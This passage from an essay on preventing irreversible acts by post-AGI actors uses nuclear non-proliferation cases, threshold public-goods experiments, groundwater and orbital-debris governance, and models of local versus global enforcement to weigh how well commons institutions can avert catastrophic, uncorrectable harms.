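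The freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors watching. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea sent the inspectors home and restarted its reactor. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993. The board reported the case to the Security Council again, but the Council imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed its first broad sanctions five days later.

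Inspectors found the discrepancy within months, which left about fourteen years to respond, but the response failed for several reasons. The Security Council could act only if none of its permanent members objected, and China was reluctant to put much pressure on a neighbour. North Korea could also leave the treaty and keep its nuclear programme, whereas a Dutch commoner who left the commons lost the pasture. Finally, the enforcers feared the last sanction, military force, almost as much as North Korea did.

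The most effective measure was the 1994 deal, which offered aid and halted the known plutonium work for longer than any penalty did. However, the uranium programme suggests that some of the effort moved to places the inspectors were not watching, much as woodcutting did in the Ugandan forests.

A nuclear test is also mild compared with an irreversible act, because a state can still dismantle its weapons afterward. The world has had many more years to bargain with North Korea since it tested. If the test had been irreversible, the sanctions that followed would have been worthless.

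### Taiwan's reactor

The same kind of enforcement succeeded in Taiwan. Its government became interested in nuclear weapons after China tested one in 1964. By 1973 it was running a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's first test. In 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan promised not to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The programme continued more quietly, and in the 1980s Taiwan began building a small plant that could have been used to extract it.

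In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute running Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, fled to the United States after years of secretly informing American intelligence about it. American officials confronted Taiwan's government with what they knew and insisted that it close the programme's reactor. Taiwan did so within months and has never built a bomb.

The penalties had risen in steps, from a warning and a promise to the loss of the reactor. The last step, as in Coevorden, took away the means of breaking the rules. It came while the work could still be reversed, because an insider supplied evidence that inspectors had not been able to get on their own.

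Taiwan depended on the United States for its security and for much of its nuclear fuel, so it could not risk testing whether the American threat was real. North Korea had little to lose from American displeasure and could threaten its neighbours. Two cases are too few to show how often such pressure works, but the contrast suggests that graduated sanctions on preparations work best against actors that need something from their enforcers. Post-AGI actors able to run their economies and defend themselves would be more like North Korea. Taiwan's enforcer was also a single powerful patron, and a committee of equals would probably not have acted as fast.

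### Acts without a visible preparation

Sanctions on preparations cannot work if no preparations are visible before the act, as can happen when an actor already has the means. A nuclear power needs months or years to build a missile but only minutes to launch it. A laboratory that lawfully stores a dangerous pathogen needs only someone willing to release it. An actor with a trained AI system or a fleet of exploration probes could turn it to a forbidden purpose by changing its instructions.

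Preparations can also be identical to permitted work until the end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states enrich uranium and extract plutonium for power stations, as Japan does under inspection, so they can get much of the way to a bomb without breaking any rule. Finally, a step may be visible but too quick for anyone to respond, in which case detecting it doesn't help.

In all of these cases, enforcement has to begin earlier, at the last step that is both visible and slow. For a probe launch, this might mean controlling who can build self-replicating machines, even for mining or research. Such controls restrict far more innocent activity than a ban on launches would, and many actors would resist them for good reasons. They also have to be in place before anyone acquires the means to launch, because after that only the decision to launch may remain.

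## Nonrenewable stocks and tipping points

Controls on laboratories and probe factories guard against harm that one actor can do alone. Other permanent losses build up from many small acts, as when coastal wells slowly draw seawater into an aquifer. How well commons institutions cope with this cumulative harm depends on how the resource responds to overuse.

A meadow regrows, so grazing fewer cows for a few summers can repair the damage from overgrazing. Peat, gold and the lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed don't replenish on any timescale that matters to their users. Taking too much of them permanently reduces what is left, but only by the amount taken. A fishery with a critical minimum population can withstand increasingly heavy fishing until the population drops below that minimum. It then collapses, perhaps permanently, and everyone loses the remaining fish as well.

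Ostrom's eight design principles all suit a renewable commons such as a grazing meadow. The principle that a user's take should fit local conditions loses its usual meaning when the stock doesn't regrow, because no yearly take above zero can go on forever. Users can only decide how fast to run the stock down and who gets it, and most of the people with an interest in that decision haven't been born. Users also become less willing to cooperate in return for others' cooperation as the stock shrinks. A miner who cheats in a mine's last season has no future share to lose, whereas a herder who cheats risks decades of good grazing. Monitoring and graduated sanctions still work fairly well, since a first offence removes only a small part of the stock.

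When a threshold is hidden, monitors can still count what each user takes, but checking the resource itself may tell them little. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) point out in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that nobody can observe fish stocks directly. A day's catch may stay high until shortly before a crash, because boats have improved or because some species gather in dense schools. Officials also can't match a penalty to the damage, since catching an extra tonne may do no lasting harm one year and end the fishery the next.

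Tipping points do the most harm to learning by trial and error. In *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, a study of Californian groundwater, Blomquist and Ostrom (1985) expected users who lack information to overuse a resource first and ask about its capacity later, when wells turn salty or catches fall. That is a tolerable way to learn on a pasture, but it is dangerous where overuse can cause a collapse. Suppose a fishery will collapse at some yearly catch between 100 and 200 tonnes, with every level equally likely, and its users raise their catch from 100 tonnes by 10 tonnes a year. Each safe year shows them that the threshold is above their current catch, which tempts them to catch more. The first increase carries a 10 percent risk of collapse. After five safe increases, the next carries a 20 percent risk, and if they never stop, they will certainly cross the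 threshold. If the collapse comes several years after the overuse that caused it, the safe years may teach them nothing about the threshold.

### A known threshold

A threshold can also help by making restraint serve each party's own interest. Hardin's pasture is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. A threshold can turn this into a coordination game, in which each party wants to cooperate as long as the others do, but only if everyone knows where the threshold is.

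In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, ten players start with €31 each. Each can buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten costing €0.10 apiece and the rest €1. Every chip pays €0.05 to each player. These payoffs alone make the game a prisoner's dilemma, because a €0.10 chip brings the group €0.50 but returns only €0.05 to its buyer.

Now add a disaster that costs every player €15 unless the group buys at least 150 chips. A fair share is 15 chips each, which costs €6. If the threshold instead lies anywhere between 100 and 200 with equal probability, the group needs 200 chips to be safe, and a fair share is 20 chips, or €11. One player's expected payoffs, in euros, are:

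| One player's choice | Threshold at 150, the other nine buy their share | Threshold at 150, the other nine buy nothing | Threshold at 100–200, the other nine buy their share | Threshold at 100–200, the other nine buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a full share | 32.50 | 10.75 | 30.00 | 6.00 |
| Buys nothing | 22.75 | 16.00 | 37.00 | 16.00 |

With the threshold at 150, a player who expects the others to pay should pay too. Paying nothing saves €6 but brings on the disaster, leaving the player €9.75 worse off. If nobody else pays, though, paying a full share wastes money. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and all ten players prefer the one without the disaster.

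The players still have to trust each other. A player who pays gains €9.75 if all nine others pay and loses €5.25 if the group falls short, so paying is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others pay is above 35 percent. If the others decide independently, each must be about 89 percent likely to pay. With the same gains and losses but 49 other players, each would have to be about 98 percent likely.

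### An uncertain threshold

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, players again have an incentive to defect. If the other nine buy 20 chips each, a player who buys none saves €11 and gives up €1 of the shared return. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent, which costs that player €3 on average, so the player gains €7 on average by defecting. A player also earns more by defecting if nobody else contributes. If every player follows this incentive, each ends up with €16 instead of €30.

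Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty it takes to change the game. Suppose the group has bought enough chips to be safe, and one player considers buying one fewer. Skipping a €1 chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the lost return of €0.05. If the uncertain range is *R* chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which costs the player €15/*R* on average. The player should buy the chip only if €15/*R* is at least €0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips. In general, full cooperation is stable if:

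width of the uncertain range ≤ each player's loss from the disaster ÷ each player's net saving from one unit less effort

With a range of 100 chips, the last €1 chip is worth only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.05 in shared return and €0.15 in lower risk), but €2 to the ten players together. The players therefore face Hardin's problem again, even though the disaster is just as bad as before.

### Results in the laboratory

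People don't always coordinate even when they know the threshold. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment in which students played in groups of six, starting with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group collected less than €120, its members risked losing everything they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none of ten when it was 10 percent.

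The failures at 50 percent are unsurprising, since a player who gave nothing would keep €20 on average, the same as one who paid a fair share in a successful group. At 90 percent, a player who gave nothing in a failing group would keep only €4 on average, yet half the groups still failed. These players could not discuss a plan or make pledges.

Barrett and Dannenberg let players propose a group target and pledge an amount before they chose, though neither was binding. They recruited students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten to play one round for the stakes described above:

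| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player in a disaster | Groups that removed all risk |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 |

The sharp drop comes between a range of 10 chips and one of 20, as the theory predicts. The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Among the twenty groups with the widest range, only four had any chance of avoiding it, at most 20 percent, and none of them did. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, which also fits the theory, because the average loss stayed the same.

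When players knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 18 percent in the 100-to-200 condition with a fixed loss. Many players in that condition made high pledges to encourage others to contribute, then contributed less themselves.

The three papers provide less independent evidence than their number might suggest. The figures for the 150 and 100-to-200 conditions in the 2014 paper match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014) also seems to use these groups, and adds a condition with no threshold. Groups with no threshold bought an average of 49 chips, compared with 77 when the threshold was uncertain and 151 when it was known. Fear of a threshold therefore increases effort, even when the increase is too small to avoid crossing it.

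Real thresholds are usually more uncertain than the ones in these games. Players in Magdeburg at least knew that every value in the range was equally likely. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* found that uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know the probabilities.

### A warning halfway through

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment that complicates the usual conclusion that uncertainty about a threshold destroys cooperation. They recruited 750 people online and assigned them to groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six conditions. Each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group missed the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left. Players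 made proposals and pledges before the first round and again before the sixth.

When the threshold was 100 tokens, every group reached it. When it lay somewhere between 50 and 150, contributions were not significantly lower, and 80 percent of groups still paid in at least 100 tokens. Hurlstone and colleagues think this was because the range was narrower than in earlier experiments with several rounds. The groups' contributions were close to the total of about 119 tokens that their model predicts when players maximise the group's earnings. The model predicts a total of about 66 when each player maximises their own.

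Repeated rounds may have helped too, because players could see whether others were contributing and respond. But uncertainty reduced contributions in earlier experiments that also had several rounds, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The groups were also far from safe, since a group that contributed 119 tokens still had about a 31 percent chance of disaster if the threshold could be as high as 150.

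Groups did much worse when they had to give up more to be safe. When they knew the threshold was 150 tokens, which took three quarters of their money, only 64 percent reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, 28 percent reached 150 tokens. Knowing the threshold may therefore not be enough when safety requires a large sacrifice, as it probably would for a power that had to give up a chance at dominance.

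In the remaining conditions, groups were first told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150. Before the sixth round, some learned that it lay between 135 and 165, and others that it lay between 145 and 155. They now had to contribute more to stay safe, much as countries would have to cut emissions further if dangerous warming turned out to begin at 1.5°C instead of 2°C. Contributions rose sharply in both conditions, and every group that received the more precise warning reached 100 tokens. But only 28 percent of the groups with the vaguer warning and 36 percent of those with the precise one reached 150. Neither share was significantly higher than among groups that had faced a threshold of 100 to 200 from the start.

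The warning came late, with five rounds left, when a group's five members could add at most 100 more tokens between them. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by then needed 90 more to reach 150, so its members could hold back only 10 in total.

A warning may work better when it confirms the existing target. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports an earlier experiment with 240 people in groups of six, in which the threshold could lie anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay within 30 percent of $120, which made no difference. Groups that learned it lay within 10 percent avoided disaster more than twice as often as groups that got no warning, though still not reliably.

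The warnings in these experiments were always true, but a real-world warning may be a false alarm. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues argue in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (2025) that the statistical patterns researchers use to detect an approaching tipping point can have other explanations. The games also leave out much of politics. Players in all these conditions started with equal sums, could not punish each other, and could lose only a modest amount of money.

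Among the irreversible acts post-AGI actors might commit, gradually handing decisions to AI systems fits these games best. Beyond some point, people may be unable to take back control, but nobody knows where that point is or has a good way to assign probabilities to it. If the experiments are any guide, people who knew such a point existed would show some restraint, but probably too little.

### Seawater under Los Angeles

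Where there is no clear natural threshold, people can sometimes create one by agreement. The water producers Ostrom (1965) studied did this in West Basin, on the coast of Los Angeles County. The basin served about 250,000 people by 1950 and was the lowest in a chain of connected groundwater basins. The producers had the same incentives as Hardin's herders, so they kept pumping while seawater spread into their wells.

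Blomquist and Ostrom describe how the pumpers escaped from this trap over about twenty years. Their association set dues and votes in proportion to the water each member pumped. They used their court case partly to establish the facts, and a state water agency worked out how much each party was pumping and how much the basin could supply. The pumpers then drew up a plan for everyone to cut back, which would become binding only when 80 percent of the parties had signed.

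This clause worked much like a known threshold. Pumpers could sign early without the risk of cutting back alone, and anyone who wanted the plan to succeed had reason to sign. The clause could not bring in the last 20 percent, but the court's final judgment in 1961 bound every party. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar effect in the technical standards that reduced oil pollution from tankers. Adopting those standards became more worthwhile for each country as more countries did so.

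The state agency stayed on to record each user's pumping, and the users paid two thirds of the cost. The replenishment district funded its work by taxing pumping. A line of wells injected fresh water to hold back the sea. Blomquist and Ostrom compared about 25 years of records from before the programme with 30 years from after it began. Pumping had fallen to a level the basin could sustain, and seawater had not further damaged the water's quality.

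Blomquist (1992), in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, found that seven managed basins had all stopped depleting their groundwater. Users complied so well that nobody had ever been penalized, even in basins managed for almost fifty years. But they shared the burden unevenly. Court cases over pumping rights drove out many small pumpers, though Blomquist could not say how many because urban growth was pushing them out at the same time.

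No outside authority imposed the limits on southern California's pumpers, as Ostrom stressed in a passage reproduced in Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom* (2014), but the pumpers relied heavily on courts and public agencies. They could also buy imported water, so they could pump less without using less. And they had warning, because salt reached some wells long before it could have ruined the whole basin.

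In 1959 a water agency formed along the Mojave River, in the desert to the north-east, expecting imported water to arrive in 1972. Its board, some upstream pumpers, and a group of lawyers and engineers tried to settle everyone's pumping rights on the model of the coastal basins. The attempt collapsed after ten years and left the pumpers hostile to each other. They got a court settlement in 1996, after the city of Barstow sued. Blomquist traced most of the failures in the region to people who imposed a standard formula or moved ahead before users agreed on how serious the problem was.

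West Basin was also unusual. The Environmental Defense Fund (2018), an American campaign group, wrote that only a few groups of users in California had managed to limit their pumping, despite evidence that limits would bring large economic gains. Although California has some of the best-known examples of self-governed groundwater, a 2014 state law now requires local agencies to bring badly depleted basins into balance and lets the state step in if they fail.

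### Debris in orbit

No state has authority over all the governments and companies that share Earth's orbits. A few hundred kilometres up, traces of air drag dead satellites down within years, so the orbit recovers much as a pasture does. Higher up, debris can stay for centuries. Each collision creates fragments that can cause further collisions, and beyond some critical amount of debris, this cascade could make an important orbit unusable. Barrett and Dannenberg cite it as another example of a dangerous threshold.

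Nobody can say exactly how much orbital debris would set off a cascade of collisions. NASA researchers calculated in 2006 that debris in some orbits would keep increasing even if all launches stopped. Since a cascade can unfold over decades, operators might pass the critical point long before their satellites start to fail, and if they relied on trial and error, they would learn the limit too late to stay below it.

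Most of the rules on space debris are still weak. The guidelines that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2007 are voluntary. National regulators can go further. In 2022 the American communications regulator cut the time that satellites may stay in low orbit after their missions from 25 years to five. The next year it fined the broadcaster Dish $150,000, its first penalty over space debris, for leaving a retired satellite in the wrong orbit. But the regulator can bind only operators that need its permission, and it cannot fine a foreign government.

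A foreign government can do much more damage than a careless broadcaster. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Most of the harm from orbital debris adds up from many small contributions, but that one test did as much damage as many years of ordinary littering.

### When one actor decides

When harm is the sum of many people's actions, others can usually make up for someone who does too little. Two of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed even though they knew the threshold, each because one player gave far less than promised. The other nine players had plenty of money left to cover the gap, but they couldn't respond because everyone chose at the same time. If all ten had planned to buy 17 chips instead of 15, at an extra cost of €2 each, any nine of them would have bought 153, enough to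 avoid the disaster.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel* describes an experiment that compared games in which contributions are added together with "weakest link" games, in which nobody can compensate for a low contributor. Uncertainty about the threshold did not affect contributions in the additive games, which agrees with Hurlstone and colleagues' result at the lower threshold but conflicts with Barrett and Dannenberg's. The uncertainty was especially damaging in the weakest-link games. Non-binding pledges helped in both types of game, and most in the weakest-link games.

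Preventing a pathogen release or a probe launch is a weakest-link problem, because a single act is enough to cross the threshold. That makes the threshold certain, but the certainty deters only actors who expect to suffer from crossing it. West Basin's plan could take effect with a fifth of the pumpers still outside it, whereas a ban on probe launches works only if every actor able to launch one complies.

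## Many local enforcement bodies or one global body: the models

Getting every actor to comply takes enforcement, which has to be funded. The actors could fund one body for the whole world, or form small groups that each police their own members. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, compared these options in a mathematical model of climate agreements. They found that local bodies did far better when the danger was low, and concluded that a polycentric approach beats a single global institution.

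### How the model works

The model has 100 actors, who form groups of four at random. Each actor starts with 1 unit and follows one of three strategies. Cooperators contribute 0.1 to their group's goal, and defectors contribute nothing. Punishers contribute 0.1 and also pay a tax of 0.03 towards a body that fines defectors 0.3 each. A group reaches its goal if at least three of its four members contribute. If it falls short, everyone in it loses everything with probability *r*.

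Write *b* for the starting sum, *c* for the contribution, *t* for the tax and *f* for the fine. The average payoffs are:

- **Cooperator:** *b* − *c* if the group reaches its goal, (1 − *r*)*b* − *c* if it falls short
- **Punisher:** a cooperator's payoff − *t*
- **Defector:** *b* if the group reaches its goal, (1 − *r*)*b* if it falls short, and in both cases − *f* if an enforcement body is working

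With a 20 percent risk of disaster, this gives:

| | Group reaches its goal | Group falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Punisher | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Defector, no working body | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Defector, working body | 0.70 | 0.50 |

An enforcement body works only if at least a quarter of the actors it covers, called punishers, pay for it. A local body with four members therefore needs one punisher, while the global body, with 100 members, needs 25.

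At each step, one actor reconsiders its strategy, without planning ahead. It has a 1 percent chance of picking a strategy at random. Otherwise it compares its average payoff with that of another randomly chosen actor, and copies that actor with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other actor earns. If a defector earning 0.70 compares itself with a punisher earning 0.87, it copies the punisher about 70 percent of the time.

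Vasconcelos and colleagues then calculated what share of groups reach their goal on average over the long run:

| Risk of disaster if a group falls short | One global body | Local bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

Most groups succeed at the higher risk even with no enforcement, because they have a lot to lose. At best, the global body did slightly better than no enforcement. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) recomputed the low-risk case and got almost the same figures, 0.07 and 56.6 percent. Vasconcelos was also on that team, so this confirms the arithmetic but is not independent support for the model.

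### Why the global body runs out of money

When there are only a few punishers, they each pay 0.03 for a global body that doesn't yet work, so they earn less than everyone else. Random changes occasionally raise their number above 25. Defectors then start paying fines, others copy the actors who contribute, and soon nearly everyone contributes.

In the model, the body's own success leads to second-order free-riding. The body now has almost nobody to fine, but punishers still contribute to it, so they earn 0.87 while cooperators earn 0.90. A punisher who compares itself with a cooperator switches about 54 percent of the time, and a cooperator who compares itself with a punisher about 46 percent. The number of punishers therefore shrinks slowly until it falls below 25. Fines then stop for all 100 actors at once, and defection spreads again.

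Local punishers also earn 0.03 less than cooperators, but no single departure ends all enforcement. If the number of punishers falls from 25 to 20, the global body stops working, while with local bodies the share of groups with at least one punisher falls only from about 69 to 60 percent. The population tends to settle with many cooperators and enough punishers to keep defectors from taking over. Even so, Vasconcelos and colleagues say neither kind of institution is robust to free-riding.

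An obvious remedy is to fine actors who don't pay for enforcement. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, modelled actors who interact mainly with their neighbours, and found that a punishment fund lasts only if it punishes those who don't pay into it. In the 2013 model, a fine just above 0.03 would make not paying unprofitable. A fund that collects money in advance also shows who hasn't paid. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) points out that if actors merely promise to punish violators themselves, nobody can tell who would keep the promise once everyone cooperates. This problem would be acute in a world that had to prevent every irreversible act, because the promises would go untested for as long as the arrangement worked.

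Governments mostly avoid the problem by making people pay taxes. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) argues that institutions funded by compulsory contributions are a realistic form of governance. The global body in the 2013 model depends entirely on volunteers. This makes it much weaker than a central authority that could tax every actor, so its failure is hardly evidence against a singleton. Central schemes can also succeed in this kind of game. *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (He, Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) found that cooperation under such a scheme could rise suddenly as conditions varied.

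But great powers would first have to let a world body tax them, and they have good reasons not to. If they refuse, a voluntary global body may be the only kind available, and the problem shown in the model applies to it.

### Letting groups choose fines or rewards

Enforcement bodies can also reward contributors. Sun and colleagues replaced fines with rewards of the same size. At 20 percent risk, this raised success with local bodies from 56.6 to 99.87 percent, but success with a global body stayed at 0.07 percent.

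The local figure looks implausibly good, and it depends on very cheap rewards. When one actor in a group of four pays 0.03, every contributor in the group, including the payer, receives 0.3, for a total of 1.2 if all four contribute. Sun and colleagues also tried making rewards and fines depend on the money collected. In some settings where the institution only doubled that money, success fell close to zero whichever incentive they used.

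*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) lets each group choose between fining defectors and rewarding contributors. Groups have eight members and need six contributors. Some contributors also pay 0.03 towards a local institution, which needs at least two payers and can spend twice what it collects. The payers decide by majority vote whether the institution fines or rewards. If they tie, it splits its money between the two.

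They measured how high the risk of disaster had to be before about half of the groups succeeded:

| Local institution | Risk needed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5% |
| Fines only | 69.5% |
| Rewards only | 67.5% |
| Elected by the payers | 64.0% |

Elections did best because they leave open more ways out of general defection. Cooperation can start when more actors pay for rewards, which was the more common route, or when more actors pay for fines. Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, similarly found that rewards were better at starting cooperation in their model and fines were better at sustaining it.

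Elections help, but only modestly. In one version with 70 actors, the population still spent most of its time near universal defection whenever the risk was below 50 percent. The 2013 result for low risk therefore seems to depend heavily on its large fines. In Garrido and colleagues' model, two actors who vote for fines have 0.12 to spend. That is enough to deter one defector, who saves 0.1 by not contributing, but two defectors lose only 0.06 each and still gain by defecting. The larger groups probably also made cooperation harder.

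Garrido and colleagues cited the 2013 result as a reason to study only local bodies. They did not test a global body, so their paper adds nothing to the case against one.

### When every group has to succeed

In the 2013 model, each group has its own public good. If one group fails, its four members may lose everything, but the other groups keep what they have. By contrast, an irreversible act such as releasing a pathogen could ruin everyone, even if all the other groups policed their members well.

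When every group must succeed, the chance of overall success can be much lower than the chance for any one group. As an illustration, which Vasconcelos and colleagues did not calculate, suppose that the 100 actors are divided into 25 groups of four, and that the groups succeed or fail independently. If each group has a 97.6 percent chance of success, the chance that all 25 succeed is 0.976^25, or about 54.5 percent. If each has a 56.6 percent chance, the chance that all succeed is less than one in a million. For a 99 percent chance that all succeed, each group would need a chance of about 99.96 percent.

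Local bodies still do better than the global body, whose 95.3 percent would give only about 30 percent for the whole, but neither arrangement is nearly safe enough.

Like the earlier survival calculation, this one is too pessimistic because it assumes the groups succeed or fail independently. All the groups draw their members from the same population, so they tend to do well or badly together. Góis and colleagues found that under fines, their population spent most of its time at either very high or very low cooperation.

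In another respect the calculation is too optimistic, because its success rates are long-run averages, which treat a population that collapses and recovers as partly successful. Actors keep making random changes, so the model's population will eventually pass through every possible mix of strategies, including universal defection. It can recover from that, but for irreversible acts the important figure is the time to the first failure.

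In *The role of peer reward and punishment for public goods problems*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2020) tested in a laboratory what happens when groups with separate enforcement share one public good. Groups of 16 people in Japan contributed to a common fund over 15 rounds. In two versions of the experiment, the researchers divided each group into local groups of four, and people could reward or punish only members of their own local group.

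When each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every player, the contributor's local group got back 1.6 in total, and contributions stayed high. When each unit returned only 0.1 to every player, the 16 players together still got back 1.6, but the local group got back just 0.4, and contributions were much lower and fell over time. With the same low return, contributions stayed high if all 16 players could reward and punish each other. Local enforcement therefore worked only when the local group got back more than its member contributed.

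The experiment was small, with 10 to 18 groups in each version, and people did the enforcing themselves, without a funded institution. It still suggests which irreversible acts local bodies might prevent. A bloc of states would have a strong reason to stop a member from releasing a plague that could kill the bloc's own people, but much less reason to stop a member from launching a probe that might claim a star system for the bloc.

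Several groups can sometimes do better than one even when they share the benefits. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2020) models players who know nothing about the game except what they and others earn. In a single coalition, all members receive the same benefit whether or not they contribute. Defectors therefore always earn more, and cooperation collapses as other players copy them, however valuable it is. With many overlapping coalitions, players see different levels of cooperation lead to different results, and they can learn that contributing is worthwhile. Players learned to cooperate without any punishment, and even when part of the benefit went to outsiders.

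It is a good argument for trying many agreements on climate or fisheries, where parties to the other agreements can learn from one that fails, but not for experimenting with irreversible acts.

### Equal actors and guaranteed fines

All the actors in the 2013 model are equally strong, so none can refuse to pay a fine. Once an enforcement body has enough money, it detects and fines every defector. One punisher in a group of four can pay 0.03 and take 0.3 from each of the other three. A state that spent 3 percent of its wealth on enforcement could rarely impose such fines on three equally strong neighbours, let alone on a superpower. Unequal power could hurt local bodies most, because a dominant actor might outweigh the other three members of its group but not the other 99 actors combined.

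The case for local bodies also depends on the number of actors, because it rests partly on how hard it is to keep 25 of 100 actors volunteering. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that a local body turns into a global one as the group grows to include everyone. If only eight actors could build self-replicating probes, a single body for all of them would need two volunteers under the same one-quarter rule, and the model would give much less reason to divide them into groups.

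The local bodies in the model also don't interact. They don't share information, settle disputes between groups or follow any overarching rules, and the only link between groups is that actors copy one another. The centres in a polycentric system take each other into account, so the model tests many separate enforcers but not how they might work together.

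## Linking local institutions into a global system: climate and ozone

Climate policy and the protection of the ozone layer are the two largest attempts to get separate centres of authority to work together on a resource that everyone shares. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Elinor Ostrom, Burger and colleagues found the lessons from local commons encouraging, but listed six reasons why global commons would be harder to govern.

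### Six obstacles

A global resource has billions of users, and large groups find it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them. Those users belong to many cultures, and rich and poor countries often disagree about what is fair. Global resources also affect one another, as forests and the climate do. Change keeps getting faster, so old lessons go out of date and people may cross a threshold before they notice it. A treaty binds only the governments that consent to it, which lets some of them hold out for special privileges. There is also only one Earth to experiment on, so people who ruin the atmosphere cannot move elsewhere, as villagers who ruined a pasture once could.

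Nesting smaller institutions within larger ones is meant to help with the number and variety of users. A world body can deal with about 200 governments, which deal with their own provinces and firms, and each country can choose measures that suit it. But the larger body has to build on the smaller ones. In Nepal, farmers had built five irrigation systems from mud, stone and trees, and the government replaced them with a single modern one, Chiregad. Its designers studied the engineering but ignored the farmers' rules, and Chiregad has never reliably supplied more than two of the five villages. Nepalese farmers' own systems generally do better. On 97 of them, the fields farthest from the intake were in use for the equivalent of 2.37 full seasons a year, compared with 1.82 on 21 government systems.

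Separate institutions can also limit the damage from a bad policy. Ostrom and colleagues describe a grassland that crosses three countries. Russia and China had put herders into state collectives, and China later divided its pasture among households, while Mongolia let herders keep moving their animals between shared seasonal pastures. About three quarters of the Russian part was degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese part and only a tenth of the Mongolian part. If China and Mongolia had copied Russia, the whole region might have become as degraded as the Russian part.

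Suppose ten valleys each have a 20 percent chance of choosing rules that ruin their pasture. If they all adopt the same rules, there is a 20 percent chance of losing every pasture. If they choose independently, that chance falls to about one in ten million. This is a good argument for diversity when each valley suffers only from its own mistakes. But if a single mistake anywhere ruined all ten pastures, independent choices would be much worse than a common rule, because the chance of at least one mistake is about 89 percent. Climate change lies between these cases, since one country's bad policy hurts everyone a little, while a pathogen release is close to the second case.

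Nesting local institutions within a global system does least to solve the problem of consent. It has the advantage of letting local bodies act without waiting for a treaty, but a government that refuses to join one can still go on polluting. In California, a court could bind the last fifth of the pumpers without their consent, but no court has that power over countries.

### Ostrom's climate proposal

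Ostrom applied these ideas to climate change in a 2009 report for the World Bank and in her 2010 article. She began by noting that cutting emissions has local benefits as well as global ones. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city with fewer cars has cleaner air. Suppose a measure costs a city $10 million and the city's share of the climate benefit is worth only $100,000. The climate benefit alone gives the city no reason to adopt the measure, but if the measure also saves $12 million in fuel and medical bills, the city gains even without a treaty.

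She also expected many centres to find out faster what works. At Oberlin College in Ohio, feedback, education and incentives together cut dormitory electricity use by 32 percent. Ten north-eastern American states had begun auctioning permits for power stations to emit carbon dioxide, and the European Union had set up a much larger market covering about 12,000 industrial plants. Finally, she thought the trust on which cooperation depends was easier to build in small and medium-sized groups that could share information with each other.

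Much of Ostrom's evidence consisted of pledges, which are easy for a mayor to make. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5 percent below their 1990 level. Ostrom acknowledged that all these efforts had not yet produced a major fall in global emissions. Local benefits also encourage a city to adopt only the measures that pay for themselves, which usually excludes the last and most expensive cuts.

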